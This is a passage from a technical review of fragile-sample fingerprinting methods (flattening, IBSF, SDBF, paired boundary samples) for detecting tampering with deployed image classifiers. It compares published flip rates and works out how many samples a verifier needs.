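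The reported timing shows that the experiments did not try every pixel value in each round. The 10,000 rounds took 160 seconds, or 16 milliseconds each. Trying every value in that time would mean running some 770,000 images per second through a 19-layer network on a consumer graphics card. One ordinary gradient computation fits easily within 16 milliseconds. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers and needs the parameters of each one. Making the samples this way therefore requires white-box access, meaning access to the inside of the model.

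Later descriptions by some of the same researchers partly correct this. *FTG* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls the successor to this method "score-based". The successor also lets the owner specify a target pattern of probabilities instead of always aiming for an even split. Gao and colleagues' survey lists the 2024 paper among methods that need white-box access to generate samples and black-box access to check the model.

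The mislabelling doesn't matter to an owner, who already has the parameters. For this reason, Bai and colleagues argue that making samples through queries has no real advantage. They also argue that it adds a risk, because if the model being queried has already been altered, the recorded labels will come from the altered model and later checks will miss the alteration. The mislabelling matters more to an outside auditor with only query access, who can't practically use this method and has to get the samples and recorded labels from the owner.

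### How often the samples flip

Yin and colleagues tested the method on four image classifiers. They used ResNet networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), and a VGG-19 network for TinyImageNet. They took 100 fragile samples for each classifier, altered the model, and calculated the flip rate. They compared this with the flip rate for ordinary test images (each dataset has 10,000).

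They altered the models in two ways. First, they fine-tuned them on normal training images with a low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. This is harder to detect than poisoning because the model doesn't learn any new errors from normal images. Second, they added the parameter noise described earlier. The table gives the results for the weakest setting of each.

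| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Fine-tuning at learning rate 0.00001: ordinary images | Fragile samples | Noise with standard deviation 0.0001: ordinary images | Fragile samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.7% | 0.06% | 74% | 0.00% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.3% | 1.21% | 75% | 0.05% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.7% | 4.91% | 83% | 2.12%* | 56%* |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 60.1% | 2.90% | 50% | 1.47% | 22% |

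*The weakest noise tested on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.001, ten times that of the others.

In every row, fragile samples flipped far more often than ordinary images. After fine-tuning, the flip rate was about 62 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as high on TinyImageNet. The weakest result, 22%, is 15 times the rate for ordinary images. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 fragile samples, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22% figure is about 14% to 30%.

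The noise results fit the explanation based on gaps and ties. When the noise was ten times stronger, 83% of the fragile samples flipped on CIFAR-10 and 94% on TinyImageNet, close to the 90% and 99.5% expected from random changes to perfect ties among 10 and 200 classes. With the weaker noise, the rate fell only to 70% on CIFAR-10 but to 22% on TinyImageNet, most likely because the noise was too small to close the remaining gaps between the top classes on TinyImageNet.

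Oddly, raising the fine-tuning learning rate a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, increased the flip rate only from 75% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 50% to 53% on TinyImageNet. One possible cause is batch normalisation, a component of these networks that keeps running averages of the data passing through it. Fine-tuning normally updates those averages regardless of the learning rate, so even the lowest rate may have changed the model more than expected. If so, the results at 0.00001 are weak evidence of how small a change to the weights the samples can detect, and the noise results are better evidence.

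A later test by Gao and colleagues, which shares two researchers with the original, found much lower flip rates for the same method. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier at a learning rate of 0.00001, 31% of the fragile samples flipped, compared with 75% in the original experiment. Gentler tampering can't explain the difference, because 12.7% of ordinary images also flipped, ten times the original rate. They made the fragile samples with a step of 0.001, a hundred times the original step for CIFAR-10, which probably left the images further from a tie. They also used a smaller network. On their classifier for 102 kinds of flower, fragile samples flipped only slightly more often than ordinary images, at 13.8% compared with 12.0%.

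The method did better in the quantisation test. Storing the parameters with 8 bits flipped the predictions for 29% of the fragile samples on CIFAR-10, 59% on German traffic signs and 33% on flowers. It flipped fewer than 1% of the predictions for ordinary images on each dataset. These rates vary too much for an owner to rely on published figures. Before uploading the model, the owner can alter a few copies of it, run the finished samples through them, and measure the flip rate.

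### How visible the changes are

A fragile sample should look like a normal query, or a dishonest host could recognise it and treat it differently. Researchers measure the difference between the two images with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and r is the root-mean-square change per value, then

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1/r)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each additional 20 dB means a change one-tenth as large. The table gives Yin and colleagues' approximate figures and the equivalent change in brightness levels out of 255.

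| Dataset | PSNR | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 to 29 dB | 9 to 14 levels |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 dB | 8 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 dB | 2.6 levels |
| TinyImageNet | 55 dB | 0.45 levels |

The paper gives about 29 dB for MNIST in one place and 25 dB for an example image in another. The changes are easy to see on MNIST digits, where they appear as grey marks on a plain background. On CIFAR pictures they look like faint noise, and on TinyImageNet they are barely visible.

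TinyImageNet images needed the least change, followed by CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100. Yin and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 images need more change than CIFAR-10 images because there are more classes to even out. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but they attribute its low figure to its larger images, which can spread the change over more pixels. Another possible reason is that the search on TinyImageNet stopped further from a tie, which would also explain the low flip rate under weak noise. A high PSNR is therefore not evidence that a sample is sensitive, since an unchanged copy of the watermark sample would have the highest PSNR possible.

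At 55 dB, a typical pixel change is 0.45 brightness levels, but ordinary 8-bit image files store only whole levels. Saving the fragile sample in such a file would round many of its pixel values back to those of the watermark sample, which could undo much of the change that made it fragile. The owner can send unrounded values if the host accepts them. If the host accepts only image files, the owner should keep the sample only if the intact model's top two probabilities are still close after rounding.

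### Classifiers with many classes

Flattening becomes harder as the number of classes grows, which is the main objection to it. An image has to be almost equally plausible as a member of every class, and each pixel change that helps one class may hurt others. Gao and colleagues' survey lists this as the weakness of the 2024 version of the method.

The evidence comes from a short experiment in the paper on sample pairs. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of flattening with a step of 0.001, then measured the spread of the final scores by the absolute value of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.07 for a classifier with 10 classes, 4.46 for one with 43, and 41.95 for one with 102.

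These figures point in the expected direction, but they exaggerate the difference. The coefficient is calculated from the raw scores before softmax, and adding the same constant to every score changes their mean without changing any probability. For example, scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 have a coefficient of about 0.08. Subtracting 0.99 from each leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the coefficient to about 8. So the value of 41.95 may partly reflect a mean close to zero. The classifiers with 10, 43 and 102 classes in the paper's other experiments also differ in architecture and image size. If the same classifiers were used here, the number of classes isn't the only thing that varied. The search was also short compared with the original experiments, which used 10,000 rounds.

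In the original experiments, having many classes didn't consistently lower the flip rate. TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, had the lowest rates under the gentlest tampering, but CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, had the highest rate of all four datasets after fine-tuning.

It does make D a poor guide to whether a sample is ready. Suppose a model with 200 classes gives one class a probability of 0.02 and each of the others about 0.0049. D is then 0.0000045, five times smaller than in the three-class near-tie, because all the probabilities are small. Yet the leading class is four times as probable as any other, and its score is 1.4 above the next instead of 0.03. An owner who stopped the search when D looked small enough would store a sample that needs a change almost 50 times as large to flip it.

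The remedy is to measure the gap between the top two classes directly and keep adjusting the sample until that gap is small, whatever the value of D. The predicted label changes as soon as any other class overtakes the top one, so a sample can be very sensitive even when probability isn't split evenly among all 200 classes. Evening out the probabilities of only some classes, as Bai and colleagues do, can therefore be enough.

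## Other ways to build fragile samples, and how they compare

Flattening moves an image to the decision boundary without changing the classifier. An owner can instead choose the images first and retrain the classifier until its boundary passes close to them. The retrained classifier differs slightly from the one the owner tested, so before using this method the owner has to decide whether that difference is acceptable.

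### Retraining the classifier to fit the samples

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, generate a set of pseudo-random images from a secret key and label them by cycling through the classes. These images are not altered photographs, so they have no watermark samples. The owner then fine-tunes a trained classifier, alternating between two stages. The first stage uses ordinary images and the generated images together, until the classifier gives the generated images their assigned labels. The second uses only the generated images and penalizes the variance of each image's class probabilities to push them towards being nearly equal. The owner stops once the classifier gives all the generated images their assigned labels and its accuracy on ordinary images is high enough.

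The variance penalty makes the watermark fragile. Without it, the classifier learns to label the key's images with confidence and tends to keep those labels through later fine-tuning, which is what a robust watermark is meant to ensure.

Zhu and her co-authors' method lowers accuracy slightly, though how much is disputed. In their own tests, accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) later reported a drop from 91.2% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10. That paper proposes a rival method, but two of its three authors had also worked on the original. The owner also has to test the retrained classifier again before releasing it, and can't use the method on a classifier that is already deployed without replacing it.

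Lao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *DeepAuth*, retrain for a different reason. An owner who supplies one classifier to many customers may want each copy to answer a few test images in its own way, so that a check shows which copy a service is running as well as whether anyone has altered it. They prepare the images and the copies as follows:

1. Perturb ordinary images until the classifier mislabels them, and keep those that needed an unusually large perturbation.
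2. Of these, keep the ones whose activations inside the network least resemble those of ordinary images, so that retraining on them disturbs ordinary predictions as little as possible.
3. Adjust each image until the scores of the wrong class and the right class differ by less than 0.0005.
4. For each copy, pick ten of the images and retrain the copy until it labels them correctly.

In step 4, the training batch also includes the images that came just before and just after each chosen one in the search, with their labels unchanged. Retraining moves the boundary by a single step, from between the previous image and the chosen one to between the chosen one and the next, so the chosen image is still right beside it.

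Lao and his co-authors made 1,024 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier in this way, and over 99% of the chosen images took their new labels. Between 2.1% and 2.4% of ordinary predictions also changed, but accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points because new errors and new corrections cancelled out. Gentle fine-tuning changed only 1.21% of predictions in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, so embedding the signature can alter a classifier more than some of the tampering it is supposed to reveal. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 1.57 points, or by 0.92 points when the retraining ran more slowly, with 131 passes over the small batch instead of 79.

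On CIFAR-10, no copy passed the signature check after a simulated backdoor attack, even under a lenient rule that tolerated errors in 40% of the labels. On MNIST, 2.0% of the attacked copies passed with no errors allowed, and 24.6% passed under the lenient rule. An owner who uses this method has to record the labels that each finished copy gives the chosen images, because the original classifier labels them differently.

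### Training a generator instead

The 2022 method of Yin and colleagues also lets the owner decide the labels in advance, but it leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, a generator, to produce the images. The generator receives 100 lists of random numbers and turns each into an image. A secret key specifies the label that the classifier should give each image, again with the classes in turn. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

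L = L_cla + a · Var(P)

where L_cla is the usual classification error, measured against the key's labels, Var(P) is the variance of the classifier's probabilities, and a is a weight that the owner chooses.

The two terms conflict because the error is smallest when the key's class has all the probability, while the variance is smallest when every class has an equal share. In one published example of the compromise, the key's class has a probability of 0.245 and the next has 0.149, so their scores differ by ln(0.245/0.149) ≈ 0.50. For an image from a generator trained on the variance alone, the top two probabilities are 0.216 and 0.211, so the scores differ by about 0.02. These are single images, but they suggest that prescribing the label can make a sample much less sensitive.

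A larger weight a reduces the problem. With a = 1, fine-tuning the last layer of the classifier flipped no samples on any of the four networks tested. On the smallest network, an average of 44% of the samples flipped with a = 100, and 74% with a = 800. On CIFAR-100, with a = 4,000, the average was 32%, and at least three of the 100 samples flipped after every round of fine-tuning.

This method doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But the owner has to train a generator, which took 300 rounds in the experiments. As with flattening, the paper calls the process black-box, but training the generator requires the classifier's gradients, and therefore its parameters. The key also adds little secrecy, because anyone who has the original classifier can work out the label of any image. The images may also look odd. Yin and colleagues (2023) object that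 earlier methods of this type produce noise-like images, which a host could easily filter out.

An owner therefore has little reason to retrain the classifier or choose the labels in advance, unless each customer's copy needs its own signature. It is simpler to perturb ordinary images and record the labels the intact model gives them. The owner still has to decide what the perturbation should achieve.

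### Maximising the response to parameter changes

He and colleagues look for images whose outputs change as much as possible when the parameters change. Let W be the parameters of interest and fᵢ(W, x) the model's output for class i. If tampering adds Δw to the parameters, the ideal image maximises the total squared change in the outputs:

Σᵢ [fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x)]²

The owner doesn't know Δw in advance. For small changes, though, a Taylor expansion gives

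fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + (∂fᵢ/∂W)ᵀ Δw

The change in output i is therefore roughly the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, multiplied by the change in the parameters. He and his co-authors then drop Δw and define the sensitivity of an image as the sum of the squared lengths of these gradients:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

They treat the squared change as proportional to the squared length of the gradient. This is true on average if tampering changes each parameter by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ². Under the linear approximation, the expected squared change in output i is then σ²‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖². It isn't true of every Δw, because a change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect on the output, however long the gradient is. An attacker's changes are not random in this way, but assuming they are is reasonable when the attack is unknown.

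To make a sample, the owner starts from a natural image and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises S, within the limits on pixel values and total perturbation. Each sample took 3.2 seconds on average.

The formula can rate one sample as more sensitive than another even when its label is harder to change. In the two-weight example, the score is 2a − b, so its gradient with respect to the weights is (a, b). The squared length of this gradient is 2.00 for the watermark sample x = (1.00, 1.00) and 1.26 for the fragile sample x′ = (0.51, 1.00). By this measure x is more sensitive, yet its label changes only if the first weight falls by half, while a 2% fall is enough for x′. Using probabilities instead of raw scores as the outputs makes the two samples' sensitivities about equal, because probabilities change fastest near the boundary. Neither version directly selects for closeness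 to the boundary. A verifier who sees full probabilities can use any large change in them, but one who sees only labels can detect a change only if it crosses a boundary.

The owner also has to choose which parameters to include in W. He et al. used only the last layer. They argued that every known attack modified it and that the outputs are most sensitive to it. Gao et al. object that the owner can't know beforehand which parameters an attacker will change.

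In the original experiments, a single sample selected from 500 candidates missed 2.20% of the compromised models in one poisoning attack and 12.26% in another. It missed 48.93% of models compressed to a quarter of their size. Later tests by other researchers, described below, gave much worse results.

### Ties among several classes

The 2024 method of Bai and colleagues, intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting or IBSF, evens out the probabilities of only K classes. If T is the set of those classes, the owner changes the pixels to maximise

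H_T = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the classes in T

This is those classes' contribution to the prediction's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For K of three or more, it is largest when each class in T has a probability of 1/K. For K = 2, it is largest when both have a probability of about 0.37, which leaves about 0.26 for the other classes. That does no harm, because the two classes still tie for the highest probability. If T contains every class, the target is the same even split as in variance flattening.

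Bai and his co-authors' proof that sensitivity grows as log K depends on how they measure the divergence between the prediction before tampering, y, and the prediction afterwards, y + Δy. They use cross-entropy:

S(x) = E[−Σᵢ (yᵢ + Δyᵢ) log yᵢ]

Because they assume that tampering has no preferred direction, each Δyᵢ averages zero and drops out, which leaves

S(x) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

This is the entropy of the original prediction, which equals log K when K classes tie.

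The algebra is correct, but the result no longer depends on tampering. If nobody touches the model, Δy is zero and the formula still gives log K, so a ten-way tie on an intact model would have a "sensitivity" of about 2.3. This happens because cross-entropy is positive even between two identical predictions. The proof shows that a sample tied among more classes has a more uncertain prediction, which was true by construction.

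The conclusion survives with a better measure. Subtracting the entropy of the altered prediction from the cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are the same. Suppose tampering adds a small random amount to each class's score, independently and with variance σ². For a sample on which K classes tie and the rest have negligible probability, the expected divergence is then approximately

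½σ²(1 − 1/K)

This is zero without tampering. It rises with K, but it levels off instead of growing for ever as log K does.

For a verifier who sees only labels, the counting argument for flattened samples is simpler and needs no divergence. If K classes tie and a change to the classifier favours none of them, the label flips with probability 1 − 1/K. A backdoor that raises the score of one class on every image would violate the assumption that no class is favoured.

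The published results fit this better than log K. In one attack that changed a CIFAR-10 classifier's answer for a single chosen image, the detection rate with one sample rose from 35.7% at K = 2 to 65.2% at K = 10, a factor of 1.83. The counting argument predicts 50% and 90%, a factor of 1.8, while log K would give a factor of 3.3. Both measured rates are a little over 70% of the predicted ones, which is what we would expect if the change was too small to overcome the gaps in the remaining cases. Two figures from one attack are weak evidence, but they suggest that an owner gets most of the benefit by K = 10 and has little reason to seek ties among hundreds of classes.

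IBSF is also fast. On the same graphics card, it generated a sample for a small CIFAR-10 network in 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.32 seconds for the method of He and colleagues. For ResNet-50, a larger network, on full-size photographs, the times were 3.9 and 141 seconds. The method of He and colleagues is slower because S(x) is itself built from gradients, so each step of the search has to compute the gradient of a gradient, while the entropy needs only an ordinary gradient.

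### Steep boundaries

Two samples can be equally close to a tie and still differ in how easily their predictions flip when the weights change. In the two-weight example, if 2a is the score for "A" and b is the score for "B", the fragile sample x′ = (0.51, 1.00) scores 1.02 and 1.00, and another input, (5.01, 10.00), scores 10.02 and 10.00. Both gaps are 0.02, so softmax gives the two inputs the same probabilities, and neither variance nor entropy can distinguish them. But x′ flips when the first weight falls from 2 to about 1.961, while the other input flips at about 1.996. That change is only a tenth as large because the input's larger values multiply the effect of any change in the weights.

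The 2025 method of Bai and colleagues, steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting or SDBF, searches for inputs of the second kind. As Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, summarise it, the owner minimises

Var(z_T) − λ‖z_T‖

where z_T lists the scores of the K highest-ranked classes before softmax. The first term brings these scores together, the second makes them large, and λ sets the balance between the two. In an image classifier, the owner can't simply multiply the pixels by ten, because pixel values have a maximum. The search instead finds perturbations that produce strong activations inside the network, which have the same effect on the last layer.

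This method combines the aims of the two previous methods, closeness to a tie and a strong response to parameter changes, without computing a gradient of a gradient. But large scores are only a proxy for a strong response. For example, adding 100 to every class's bias would raise all the scores without making any label easier to flip.

### An outside comparison

Researchers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a comparison by people who invented none of the methods is valuable. Hoque and colleagues tested IBSF, SDBF and the method of He and his co-authors on nine combinations of network and dataset. For each combination, they altered the model in 30 ways and measured the flip rate of 500 samples per method and 500 ordinary images. They rounded the images to 8 bits, so the results reflect any sensitivity lost when the images are saved to a file.

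| Change to the model | Ordinary images | He and colleagues | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 15.47% | 21.36% |
| Changing the answer for one chosen image | 0.86% | 18.88% | 13.19% | 18.95% |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 76.25% | 79.42% |
| Flipping up to five bits | 2.33% | 0.03% | 47.24% | 48.01% |
| Quantisation to between 8 and 4 bits | 21.09% | 18.76% | 61.04% | 66.39% |
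| Pruning 5% to 40% of the weights | 11.61% | 9.68% | 61.39% | 62.04% |
| Average | 7.09% | 12.99% | 45.76% | 49.36% |

Most of the improvement comes from the samples being near a tie. IBSF samples flipped more than six times as often as ordinary images on average, and the steepness term in SDBF added less than four points. SDBF still came first in every row, and its advantage was clearest in the gentle fine-tuning test. Hoque and her co-authors used the official code for IBSF but had to write their own version of SDBF, so a small difference could depend on the implementation.

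The samples of He and his co-authors did worse than ordinary images in four of the six tests, including fine-tuning of the last layer, the layer they are designed to monitor. This fits the weakness in the formula, since an image can have a large gradient and still be far from any boundary. But the comparison isn't an exact test of that formula, because the adapted code combined the log-probabilities of a fixed group of classes into one number and maximised its gradient, instead of summing over every output. The fine-tuning was also very light and stopped as soon as one test prediction changed.

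The outside results are lower than the inventors' own in at least one case. For the attack on a single chosen image, IBSF's flip rate was 13% here, compared with 65% at K = 10 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. The networks, datasets and attack details all differed, so an owner can't assume that either figure will apply to their own model.

### One sample on each side of the boundary

In the two-weight example, x′ did not detect one movement of the boundary, but a second sample on the other side, x″ = (0.49, 1.00), did. The table shows what the two detect together.

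| Score on the deployed model | x′ = (0.51, 1.00) | x″ = (0.49, 1.00) | Which flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b (intact) | 0.02, "A" | −0.02, "B" | Neither |
| 1.95a − b | −0.0055, "B" | −0.0445, "B" | x′ |
| 2.05a − b | 0.0455, "A" | 0.0045, "A" | x″ |
| a − 2b + 1.5 | 0.01, "A" | −0.01, "B" | Neither |

Between them, the two samples detect any change of more than about 2% in the first weight, in either direction.

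The last row shows a change that a pair can still fail to detect. The boundary pivots around (0.50, 1.00), exactly between the two samples, so both keep their labels. The classifier is very different elsewhere; for example, it now labels (3, 3) "B" instead of "A". Only samples near other parts of the boundary would reveal this.

Gao and colleagues make their pairs in three stages:

1. Use a secret key to generate an extra layer that converts the classifier's N scores into two. Two outputs are much easier to balance than N.
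2. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the two outputs are nearly equal and as large as possible. This is much the same combination of aims as in SDBF.
3. Take very small steps towards the boundary until the label changes, and keep the last image before the crossing and the first one after it.

The third stage took less than a minute. The second took about as long as plain flattening, within 7% in every timing they report.

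The extra layer makes the check more demanding. The verifier has to apply the layer to the deployed model's outputs, so the host has to return a value for every class, not just the top label.

The small size of the steps is another practical difficulty. For two of the three networks, the final steps were 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one four-thousandth of a brightness level in an ordinary image file. Saving the two images as ordinary image files would usually make them identical, so the owner needs a host that accepts unrounded pixel values.

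Neither requirement is essential. An owner can place a pair on the boundary between the classifier's own top two classes, without an extra layer, and check it using only labels. The owner can also take larger steps so that the two images stay distinct after rounding, though this makes the check somewhat less sensitive.

### How the pairs performed

Comparing pairs with single samples would be unfair, because two samples have two chances to flip. Gao and colleagues therefore randomly paired the samples of two rival methods. They used 150 pairs per method and counted a pair as detecting the change if either sample flipped. One rival was the flattening method of Yin and colleagues. The other, by Aramoon and colleagues, balances the outputs while activating as many neurons as possible. The table shows the share of pairs that detected each change.

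| Change to the model | Dataset | Flattening | Aramoon and colleagues | Samples on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 86.13% | 85.40% | 99.59% |
| Backdoor | German traffic signs | 73.66% | 74.93% | 92.61% |
| Backdoor | Flowers | 47.60% | 48.47% | 99.20% |
| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00000001 | CIFAR-10 | 49.47% | 51.13% | 99.56% |
| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00000001 | German traffic signs | 71.75% | 75.64% | 51.43% |
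| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00000001 | Flowers | 17.12% | 15.39% | 91.82% |
| 8-bit quantisation | CIFAR-10 | 54.67% | 64.00% | 44.67% |
| 8-bit quantisation | German traffic signs | 82.00% | 83.33% | 79.33% |
| 8-bit quantisation | Flowers | 64.00% | 50.67% | 49.33% |

The pairs clearly did best against backdoors. Their advantage was greatest on the flower photographs, where they missed fewer than 1% of the changes, while the random pairs missed about half. The other methods may have been at a disadvantage, since the search for flattening samples was much coarser than in the original paper.

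On traffic signs, the pairs had a lower detection rate than both other methods at the lowest learning rate tested. The two samples of a pair were further apart on this network because the final steps were a hundred times larger, and the boundary may not have moved far enough to reach either sample. At ten times that learning rate, the pairs had a detection rate of 88%, compared with about 75% for each of the other methods.

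The pairs also detected quantisation less often than both rivals on every dataset. Gao and his co-authors suggest that random pairs benefit from being independent, while the two samples in each of their own pairs are almost the same image. Consistent with this, a single sample from their method did better than a single sample from either rival on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, one sample detected quantisation 41% of the time, compared with 29% and 34% for the rivals, and adding its partner raised the rate only to 45%.

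This explanation is incomplete. The two samples in a pair are nearly identical but have different recorded labels, so both can keep their labels only if the boundary still runs through the tiny gap between them. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits should have moved the boundary out of that gap almost every time, as very gentle fine-tuning did on the same CIFAR-10 network. Yet more than half of the CIFAR-10 pairs kept both labels. Either the quantisation test differed from the others in some way that the paper doesn't mention, or the boundary didn't run between the two samples in many of the pairs.

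At a learning rate of 0.0000000001, half of the CIFAR-10 pairs and 68% of the flower pairs still detected fine-tuning. Networks usually store their parameters as 32-bit numbers, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 0.000000001 apart, so most steps at this learning rate would leave the parameters unchanged. The running averages in batch normalisation are a likelier cause of the flipped predictions, so the results don't show that the pairs can detect parameter changes of one part in a billion.

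Pairing samples on opposite sides of a boundary helps most when few classes tie. If a boundary between two classes is equally likely to move either way, such a pair almost always detects the movement, while two independent samples beside the boundary detect it 75% of the time. But two independent samples, each at a tie between ten classes, should already detect 99% of changes that favour no class.

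### Choosing a method

IBSF with K of about 10 is a sensible default for a verifier who sees only labels. It is quick, its official code is public, and other researchers have tested it on several kinds of network. SDBF may detect slightly more tampering for a similar effort. The other methods suit more specific needs. Every method in the table except Gao et al.'s sample pairs needs only labels at the time of the check.

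| Method | Access needed to make the samples | Effect on the model | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Parameters and some training images | Retrained; accuracy falls by up to about 1 point | A model still in development, where the owner wants to assign the labels |
| Lao and colleagues | Parameters and some held-out images | Retrained separately for each copy; accuracy falls by under 0.1 to 1.6 points | Telling customers' copies apart |
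| Yin and colleagues, 2022 | Gradients through the classifier | None | Labels fixed in advance on a model that must not change |
| Yin and colleagues, 2023 (flattening) | Gradients through the classifier | None | A simple check on a model with few classes |
| He and colleagues | Gradients with respect to the parameters | None | A host that returns detailed probabilities |
| Bai and colleagues, 2024 (IBSF) | Gradients through the classifier | None | The default when the host returns only labels |
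| Bai and colleagues, 2025 (SDBF) | Gradients through the classifier | None | Very light tampering, when the host returns only labels |
| Gao and colleagues (pairs) | Gradients through the classifier | None; the verifier adds a secret layer to its outputs | Light fine-tuning and backdoors, when the host returns every score and accepts unrounded images |

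## How many fragile samples to send and when to raise an alarm

A single fragile sample often keeps its label on an altered model, so the verifier has to send several. How many depends on the flip rate. If a change to the model flips each sample with probability s, each keeps its label with probability 1 − s. If the samples flip independently, all n of them keep their labels with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so

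chance of at least one flip = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

To detect the change with probability c, the verifier needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s)

samples, rounded up.

The lowest flip rate that Yin and colleagues measured for their fragile samples was 22%, under weak noise on TinyImageNet. For a 99% chance of detecting that noise, the verifier needs n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.78 = 4.605 / 0.248 ≈ 18.5, which rounds up to 19 samples. The same noise flipped the predictions on only 1.47% of ordinary images, so the verifier would need 311 of those.

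| Flip rate s | Samples for 95% detection | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 203 | 311 | 467 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 22% | 13 | 19 | 28 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 70% | 3 | 4 | 6 |

An error in s causes an error in n. The confidence interval for the 22% figure runs from 14% to 30%, and for 99% detection the verifier would need 31 samples at the low end and 13 at the high end. A verifier who sent 19 samples when the true rate was 14% would detect the noise 94% of the time.

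A flip rate averaged over several kinds of tampering is even less reliable. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, IBSF samples flipped 45.76% of the time on average. If every kind of tampering had that rate, eight samples would be enough to limit misses to about 1%. But the rate was 76% for backdoors and only 13% for attacks that change the answer for one chosen image. Eight samples would miss about a third of these single-image attacks, a quarter of the cases of gentle fine-tuning, and about 10% of cases over all six kinds of tampering. The owner should therefore calculate n from the flip rate for the mildest change that the check has to detect. For the single-image attack, that gives 33 samples.

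### Samples that flip together

The formula is exact if the altered model is fixed and the verifier draws samples at random from a large pool in which a share s flip. He et al. counted how many ordinary images they needed to detect a compressed CIFAR-10 classifier. Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate, from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100 million, took about 63 more images, which matches the formula for a flip rate of 3.6%.

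In practice, the verifier has one set of samples and doesn't know how the model has changed. Across the possible changes, samples near the same stretch of boundary tend to flip together. In the two-weight example, suppose the owner makes 19 slightly different inputs right beside (0.51, 1.00). All flip if the first weight falls by a few per cent, and none flip if it rises. If tampering is equally likely to move the weight either way, each sample has a flip rate of 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9998% chance of detection. The actual chance is 50%, the same as for one sample.

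Real samples rarely overlap this much, but partial overlap also lowers the chance of detection. If 19 samples with a flip rate of 22% fall into five groups, and the samples in each group always flip together, the verifier has in effect sent five samples. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%.

Inactive neurons also make samples fail together. In many image classifiers, a neuron (a unit in one of the network's layers) outputs zero unless its combined input is positive. The next layer multiplies that output by a weight, so if the output is zero, changing the weight from 0.3 to 30 doesn't change the prediction for that image. In their preprint, He and colleagues derive this from the gradient, which covers only small changes, but the result holds for changes of any size to the weights leading out of an inactive neuron. Changes to the weights leading into the neuron matter only if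 they are large enough to switch it on. If a neuron is inactive for all 19 samples, none of them can reveal a change confined to its outgoing weights.

### Selecting samples that activate different neurons

He and colleagues' remedy is to make many more samples than they need and keep a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They call this maximum active-neuron cover:

1. Make a large set of candidate samples. The published experiments used 500.
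2. Run each candidate through the intact model and list the neurons that it activates.
3. Keep the candidate that activates the most neurons, and cross those neurons off.
4. Keep the candidate that activates the most of the remaining neurons, and cross those off too.
5. Repeat step 4 until the set has the required number of samples.

Suppose candidate A activates neurons 1 to 5, B activates 1 to 4, and C activates 6 to 8. The procedure picks A first. It then picks C over B, although B activates more neurons, because A already activates all of B's. Finding the best possible set would take too long with hundreds of candidates, so the procedure makes the best choice at each step without revisiting earlier ones.

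On a face-recognition network, ten samples selected in this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. The other 800 were inactive for all ten samples, so an attacker who changed only the weights leading out of those neurons would have escaped detection. Even when a sample activates a neuron, a change to that neuron's weights flips the prediction only if it moves the decision boundary past the sample.

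Other researchers spread their samples along the boundary instead. Bai and colleagues start IBSF from varied source images and argue that the resulting samples are unlikely to share a region of the boundary. For SDBF, they added a selection step, the "Max Boundary Coverage Strategy", to make the samples more diverse.

An owner could also select samples by what they detect. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) uses a similar step-by-step procedure to identify which of a known collection of models a service is running. At each step, it sends the ordinary photograph whose label should rule out the most remaining candidates, and it identified many networks with fewer than three queries. To adapt this to tampering, the owner would alter some copies of the model, keep the fragile sample whose label changes on the most copies, then add the one whose label changes on the most copies not yet detected.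 The final set needs testing on new altered copies, because results on the copies used to select it will overstate how well it detects tampering.

### How few samples were enough in the experiments

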